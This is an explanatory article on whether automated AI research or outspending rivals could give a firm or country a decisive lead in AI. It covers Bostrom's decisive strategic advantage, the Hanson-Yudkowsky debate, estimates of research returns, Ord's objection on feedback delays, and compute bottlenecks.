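# Automated research and outspending rivals as routes to a decisive lead in AI

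## What a decisive lead is and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lead, held by a company or a country, that rivals can no longer close. There are two main ideas about how one could arise. In the first, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up so much that whoever reaches this point slightly early ends up far ahead. This speed-up is called an "intelligence explosion". In the second, the leader outspends everyone on chips, data centers and deployment, earns more as a result, and reinvests the earnings, with no need for such a speed-up. A decisive lead is therefore different from an intelligence explosion, though people often treat them as the same event, and much of the disagreement about who could win an AI race depends on the difference.

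### What goes into a frontier model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers feed it data, measure the error in its outputs and adjust the numbers to reduce that error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. This work runs on specialized chips in data centers. "Compute" refers to those chips or to the amount of calculation they do. Developers need compute to test new ideas in experiments, to carry out the full training run and to serve the finished model to users. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a large training run can take up to three months or more.

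Chips alone do not make a good model. Better algorithms, data and code let a developer reach the same result with less calculation. Chan and colleagues call these software advances, as opposed to hardware advances, which improve the chips or add to their number. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = compute × software efficiency

A developer with 100,000 chips has as much effective compute as a rival with 200,000 if its software gets twice as much out of each chip as the rival's older methods do.

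People do the software work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the core work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get compute. The engineers write code, fix bugs and build datasets. Someone also has to raise money, hire staff and buy or rent hardware.

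A developer can pull ahead in two ways. If AI systems do the work of its scientists and engineers, software efficiency can rise faster than any human staff could raise it. If it has more money than its rivals, it can buy more compute, hire more people and put its models in front of more users, whether or not research gets any faster. The two routes also differ in timing. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

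### Good's explosion and Bostrom's advantage

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the research route in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

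An intelligence explosion happens only if machines get better at design faster than further improvements get harder to find. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" happen, but people still dispute that. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that recent models have gained most on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically, and argues that this does not show progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need, such as recognizing that a line of research has failed. Chan and colleagues, however, cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, the participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid automation or an early plateau, but participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible.

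Recent authors define an intelligence explosion by its speed. Chan and colleagues describe it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances compressed into months or less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and each generation is better at doing so than the last. If better software alone drives the process, with roughly the chips developers already have, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

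Good was comparing machines with people, and his argument leaves open who owns the machines and how many owners there are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, asking whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination." The holder may not use this advantage, but if it does, the outcome may be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

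The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that having one depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy may also fall short, since two nuclear-armed states can each ruin the other without either dominating.

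An intelligence explosion widens the gap between the leader and its followers. In the historical cases that Grace reports, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a follower trails by six months and capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 2^6, or 64. The follower may make exactly the same progress six months later, so the outcome depends on how much the leader can do in those six months. Besides speed, Bostrom considered how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how hard it is to stay in front.

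### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Most leads are not decisive. A first-mover advantage is an initial, time-limited lead in capability, deployment or hardware. In the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma of the research organization RAND cites Britain's former monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States' former dominance in semiconductors. Both leads eroded as rivals learned and imitated.

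Adapting Bostrom's term, Sytsma calls the opposite case decisive economic advantage, a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. The full study, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), treats this as a property of the whole competition, whereas Bostrom's term refers to a threshold of power. The direction of change therefore matters more than the size of the gap. A leader with five times its rival's AI income has only a first-mover advantage if the ratio was eight last year and will be three next year. A leader with 1.3 times its rival's income may be in a much stronger position if the extra money buys the chips that push the ratio to 1.5 and then to 2.

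An economic lead, however large, does not guarantee the power Bostrom had in mind. Sytsma says explicitly that the essay's model tracks income gaps and leaves out military and geopolitical power. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to dominate. A decisive economic advantage could pay for a decisive strategic one, but rivals would have some time to respond while the leader converted one into the other.

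### Explosions with and without a winner

An explosion and a decisive lead can come apart in both directions. Here is one invented case for each combination.

| | One actor pulls decisively ahead | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A developer automates its research, keeps the resulting models to itself and makes ten years' progress in six months. Its nearest rival still depends on human researchers. | Three developers automate their research within weeks of one another. All of them make ten years' progress in six months and finish about level. |
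| No explosion | Research speeds up only modestly. One country's AI income buys more chips every year, the chips bring in more income, and after fifteen years no rival can afford to compete. | Research speeds up only modestly. A developer leads for nine months, rivals copy its methods, and a different developer moves to the front. |

The two explosion cases start from the same technology but differ in timing and secrecy. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen inside AI companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But an explosion can also leave nobody with a decisive lead, even when only one developer has the technology. Grace points out that the copies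 of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control them. This could happen if a developer sells its best model to anyone who will buy it.

Without an intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether the leader can use its extra income to gain an advantage faster than rivals can copy or match it. RAND finds that this is sometimes possible, even without recursive self-improvement. The country in the lower-left case would then have a decisive economic advantage, but to have a decisive strategic advantage it would also need to be able to overcome its rivals' armed forces.

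The cases can also combine. Automated researchers run on chips, so a developer that has already outspent its rivals can run more of these researchers and may gain more from an intelligence explosion than a competitor with equally good software.

### The 2008 debate

The debate over whether a fast takeoff would have a single winner dates to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

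Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells almost nothing and privately uses its tools to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a program for computers in 1962 and whose team publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

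Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had left out the most important part. In his view, whatever does the improving has stayed nearly fixed throughout history. Natural selection shaped animals and human brains shaped technology, but the products rarely redesigned the process that made them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove that limit. He illustrated this roughly with a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed v, the laborer covers a distance x = vt, which grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = kx, the distance is x₀e^(kt), which grows exponentially. Technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same, so Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to do better than that. His argument was qualitative, and he declined to put numbers on it. Hanson replied that an AI able to change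 its own design might not have the wisdom to change it usefully.

They also disagreed about whether improvements would spread. Yudkowsky expected them to stay local, because AI programs differed so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned, and because any AIs sophisticated enough to trade improvements could already do AI research by themselves. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought the most likely scenario was a whole economy of specialized AIs trading knowledge and growing together. Events since then seem to partly support each of them. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like skill at one difficult job and no others, and the leading models today are general. But leads have been less local than he expected. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match frontier American models at a fraction of the cost, and Sytsma takes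 this as a sign that rivals can contest the capability gap.

Hanson put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and read Yudkowsky as putting it at more than 10%. Those odds cover speed and concentration together. On speed alone, the two were closer than later retellings suggest. Hanson extrapolated from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month, though Yudkowsky thought even monthly doubling too slow for a self-improving AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like those revolutions. Hanson was defending something close to the shared explosion in the table above.

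Hanson and Yudkowsky also briefly discussed the spending route in their debate. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor outruns the rest. Unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the margin, while leaked information and shared standards narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He also imagined an intelligence explosion set off by money, in which a slowly improving AI finds a product with almost unlimited demand, rents huge amounts of computing power, and needs only half of it to cover its costs.

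### Firms and countries

The competitors are firms in Hanson's work, projects in Bostrom's, and two economic blocs in Sytsma's model. A lead means something different in each case, though the three are easy to confuse.

A decisive lead and an intelligence explosion differ most obviously in size. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would bring it to $10 trillion, about an eighth of annual world output at the time. A developer that starts with $100 billion needs only a 100-fold increase to reach the same total. A country that produces a quarter of world output would need only to triple its production to equal all other countries combined, if their output stayed the same. One reader objected that the winner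 need not outproduce the whole world and could aim at a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano doubted that a firm could get away with this, and thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force.

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected large powers that see an intelligence explosion coming to monitor or take control of the projects involved, which is easier with a very large project than with a small one that has been secret from the start. A firm's lead over other firms could therefore become its government's lead over other governments. The usual comparison is the atomic bomb. One reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few bombs, and another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived far worse losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace found such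 dominance plausible for a country with a large share of the world's resources, but much less plausible for any small group inside the project.

A country can also lead when none of its firms does. Three American developers could be level with one another while the United States is well ahead of China. Hiring researchers away from a domestic rival can close the gap between two firms without changing the gap between countries. American export controls on chips, by contrast, hold back Chinese developers but do not determine which American developer comes first.

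## When automated research speeds itself up

The research route to a decisive lead begins when AI systems do the work of a developer's scientists and engineers. An automated researcher is a running copy of a model, so the size of the workforce depends on how many copies the developer's chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate this number for OpenAI, whose chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives about 20 million automated researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the number of tokens in a day's work is off by a factor of ten. Frontier developers now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost about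 as much to run as today's, and it counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve customers.

Going from thousands of researchers to millions would speed research up once. For an explosion, the workforce has to keep growing, and in a software intelligence explosion it grows through its own discoveries. Automated researchers find more efficient software, the same chips then run more or better researchers, and those researchers find further improvements. The argument that this loop speeds itself up has five premises:

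1. Better software gives a developer proportionally more research labor from the same chips.
2. The extra labor speeds up discovery by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.
3. Improvements go back to work in research quickly enough to build on one another.
4. AI systems can do all the tasks that AI research involves.
5. Research does not run short of anything else it needs, such as data or compute for experiments.

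If all five hold, software progress gets faster and faster without any new chips.

### From better software to more labor

If researchers find a way to run the same model on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research labor exactly doubles. Researchers can also cut the compute needed to train a model, which lets the developer train a more capable model on the same chips. But nobody knows how many copies of the old model one copy of the better model is worth as a researcher. Chan and colleagues assume that research labor still grows in proportion to the efficiency gain, and admit that this is questionable.

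The assumption may well be too cautious. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a gain in ability is worth more than the same gain in numbers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would arguably have little impact on the world. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence could make the returns to research look worse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the process in these models a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

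### The threshold

Most models of the loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in the whole economy. For AI software it becomes

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is software efficiency, L is research labor and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps at any one time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling them achieves less than that, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers.

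With a fixed human staff, L stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Automation changes this because labor now rises with software. If L is proportional to A, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c′ × A^(λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1. In plain terms, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If a doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, the enlarged workforce more than makes up for the harder problems.

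Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table below shows what happens if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.79 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| Time for the first 5 doublings | 20 months | 30 months | 59 months |
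| Time for the first 10 doublings | 26 months | 60 months | 27 years |
| Time for all further doublings to finish | 29 months in total | never | never |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 1.5, the last five take only about six months. At r = 0.7, AI systems still improve AI systems, but the feedback loop gradually dies out, and any lasting speed-up must come from the initial jump in the size of the workforce.

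### Estimating r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from the work of human researchers. These estimates use Jones's equation, which implies that if software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

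Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They used the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research effort and combined it with existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

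Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort directly, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, these figures put r just under 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gets about 1 in a similar way, by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Whitfill worked on both papers, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of software progress used. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. Their lowest estimate for frontier-scale training, 2.5-fold, would put r at about 0.8, while tenfold would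 put it at about 2.1.

There are reasons to think the true value is higher than these estimates, and reasons to think it is lower:

- Ideas spill over between fields. Language models use "residual connections", for instance, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that counting academic researchers, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, would raise r.
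- Most estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Chan and colleagues point out that they miss improvements in later training and in the tools that models use, which would also raise r.
- Compute grew very quickly over the same period. Some software improvements work well only in large training runs, so the estimates may credit software with gains that depended on new chips. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower, even before counting the compute that experiments need.

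The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, and an explosion would multiply both many times over. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It predicts that an infinite number of brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. On present evidence, r could plausibly be above or below 1.

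### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's numbers to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. For progress to become ten times as fast, software efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, an improvement of roughly 370-fold. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, based on recent estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get

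4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation is sensitive to λ as well as to r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than the separate values, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If r stays the same and λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months and a nearly 4,000-fold improvement in software. If r is 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates, it takes about three years and a millionfold improvement. It is unclear whether software can improve that much. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and nobody knows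 how far away those limits are.

If software improves ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves less than ten times as fast, because AI progress also comes from more compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 analysis from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if the stock of chips stops growing and software improves ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast as before.

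### Ord's objection

At r = 1.5, the doublings in the earlier table all fit into 29 months. Taken literally, this means that software efficiency grows without limit as that date approaches, so its curve has a vertical asymptote there. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and modelers usually assume that the equation stops describing reality before then. The asymptote still matters because most of the growth comes in the last few months before it, when even a short head start is worth a great deal. Ord argues that such growth is much harder to achieve than Jones's equation suggests.

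The equation leaves out some possibilities. It makes dA/dt, the amount by which A grows per unit of time, proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r. It is a different quantity from λ/β, though both pass 1 at the same point.) If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly larger, there is an asymptote. To see what lies between, Ord lets dA/dt be any positive function f(A). The time A takes to reach infinity is then

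t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is an asymptote. For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, but the growth rate, log A, still rises with A. A therefore grows doubly exponentially, as A(t) = A₀^(e^t), which eventually overtakes every exponential curve but stays finite at every time t.

This could happen if each automated researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already favored the same form, because Kurzweil did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of smooth equations produces this kind of growth, and a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could change it to another kind.

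Ord's main argument is that improvements take time to feed back into research. Researchers have to test an idea, train a model with it and put the model to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. A smooth equation sets it to zero, so every improvement speeds up further research immediately. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is always finite, no matter how fast the gains grow from round to round.

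For r = 1.5 and λ = 1, the table below compares the smooth equation with a version in which improvements feed back into research only once every three months. Software efficiency starts at 1.

| Month | Improvements go to work at once | Improvements go to work every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 187 | 21 |
| 27 | 2,700 | 39 |
| 30 | past the asymptote | 80 |
| 45 | past the asymptote | 63,000 |

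Growth in the right-hand column is still faster than exponential, but it has no asymptote. Ord concludes that this kind of growth is the default once the loop takes time.

Growth reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems work on making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

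Ord proves that A grows without bound in finite time, giving a vertical asymptote, if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one. Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is astronomically fast but there is no asymptote. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, there is an asymptote.

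Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the "scaffold", the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He therefore expects an explosion to pass through several stages. Progress starts as exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As automation shortens the research loop, growth becomes faster than exponential. When the loop cannot get any shorter, progress settles into a much steeper exponential, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

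In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar limit with a different model. In this model, a small extra gain in research ability either grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. If the gain grows 1.5-fold per cycle and each cycle takes six months, it can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the developer fits into each cycle. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback. Burtsev also shows that rising difficulty can stop the gain from growing before a research approach reaches its limits.

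Ord's objection rules out infinite growth but not a decisive lead. In the right-hand column of the table, a leader with a three-month head start is ahead of its rival by a factor of 1.4 in month 12 and about 7 in month 45. Under ordinary exponential growth, that factor would not change. It therefore rises while growth is faster than exponential, stays constant during the steep exponential that follows, and falls as the leader levels off, provided the follower can reach the same level. How far ahead the leader gets depends on how long the loop keeps getting shorter. Ord adds that even without further acceleration, progress at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of advances every year.

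An explosion may also be hard to recognize while it is happening. Whether growth has an asymptote, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a short period can't settle the question. For example, if a measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and that pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That function has no asymptote, though many people would conclude from the first three months that the measure was heading for one.

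### Long training runs

Training is probably the slowest part of the loop today. If every round needed a full three-month training run, a developer could complete only about four rounds a year.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training and better tools, without starting from scratch. They can also make training more efficient. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each round could be shorter than the last. If training becomes four times as efficient, a three-month run takes about three weeks.

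But a developer can use an efficiency gain only once, either to train an equally good model in a quarter of the time or to train a better model in the same three months. The calculation behind the 17-month figure assumes that more efficient training makes the researchers more capable, so none of the gain is left to shorten the run. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress. They would probably slow a software explosion without preventing it, since progress can still accelerate when each cycle takes a fixed amount of time.

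### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

The threshold of r = 1 applies only after full automation. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI systems can do nine weeks' worth of the work almost instantly. If a person still has to do the rest, the project takes one week, however many AI systems are added. The pace has increased tenfold, but it can't increase further until someone automates the remaining task.

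Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem within the software itself. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute it needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, perfect code could only double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of whatever AI systems cannot yet improve. They expect AI systems to be most useful where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less useful where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures.

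Chan and colleagues reply that such tasks need not prevent an explosion, citing a model by Davidson, Halperin and other economists in which fast enough automation leads to explosive growth despite bottlenecks. The model assumes automated hardware research as well as software research, so it only indirectly supports an explosion through software alone. Chan and colleagues also concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

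The loop could in principle sustain itself before automation is complete, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Existing estimates imply that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, those 4.5 points must also double the effective amount of research, or the next doubling will take longer. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by roughly 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% and rising.

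*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviews the possible bottlenecks and does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. The researchers could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a weaker claim than calling one likely, and it seems about right for hard-to-automate tasks, where both sides are reasoning mostly from theoretical models.

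### Data

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion could look less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data.

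In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved this problem by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well because an automated researcher can change training code, run it and see whether the new version works better. AI systems can also filter existing data and write new practice problems. In biology, by contrast, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. A lack of data therefore seems less likely to stop automated research from speeding itself up than to limit what the resulting systems can do in fields like biology.

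Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones doing so. A developer could therefore be years ahead of its rivals at designing algorithms but only slightly ahead at running a factory or developing a drug. To dominate its rivals, it would need its lead in AI research to carry over into work where results are slower and harder to check.

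## Whether automated research still needs more compute

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training some models, which takes chips. The argument for a software intelligence explosion assumes that research will not run short of compute for these experiments. If automated researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, a developer with superior software could overtake a rival with more hardware. If they can't, millions of them will end up waiting for the same experiments to finish. The developer that has bought the most chips will then probably make the fastest progress, so a lead in automated research would depend on outspending rivals.

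Epoch AI points out that developers with a lot of compute already have an advantage in developing algorithms, because testing whether an algorithm works well at large scale takes a lot of compute. Developers with less compute can try to make up for this with better ideas, as DeepSeek has done with several new algorithms.

### How easily labor replaces compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a developer minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and a developer with plenty of one can get by with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits the research.

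Economists usually work with a production function that assumes σ stays the same however much of each input a developer uses:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use K^γ × L^(1−γ) in that case.

Take equal weights (γ = 0.5) and start with one unit of each input, so that F = 1. Then keep compute at 1 and raise labor to 100. If σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and

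F = (0.5 + 0.5/100)^(−1) ≈ 2.

If σ = 2, the exponent is 1/2, and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

The table below shows research effort for other amounts of labor, with compute still at 1.

| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labor can raise research effort above 2. There is a ceiling for any elasticity below 1, and with equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). But the three columns are almost the same when labor doubles, so we can learn little from data on ordinary business conditions about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

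Which of two developers is ahead can also depend on the elasticity. Suppose the first has two units of compute and 100 units of labor. The second has one unit of compute, but better software gives it 200 units of labor. At σ = 0.5, the first produces 3.9 units of research effort and the second produces 2.0. At σ = 2, the first produces 33 and the second produces 57.

### Evidence from four AI companies

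Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this production function with the model of rising difficulty that most work on automated research uses. They find that a software intelligence explosion requires both that labor can replace compute (σ above 1) and that the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion would still be possible if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but then human researchers could set one off without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

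At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but extra labor counts for less because compute stays fixed, and an explosion requires r to exceed 1/(1−γ). If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, r has to be above 3, far higher than any of their central estimates. Compute could therefore prevent an explosion even if it never became a hard limit.

Nobody can yet observe σ for fully automated research, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff responded to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

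The two versions of the analysis give opposite answers. When the inputs are labor and raw compute, σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. In that version, σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

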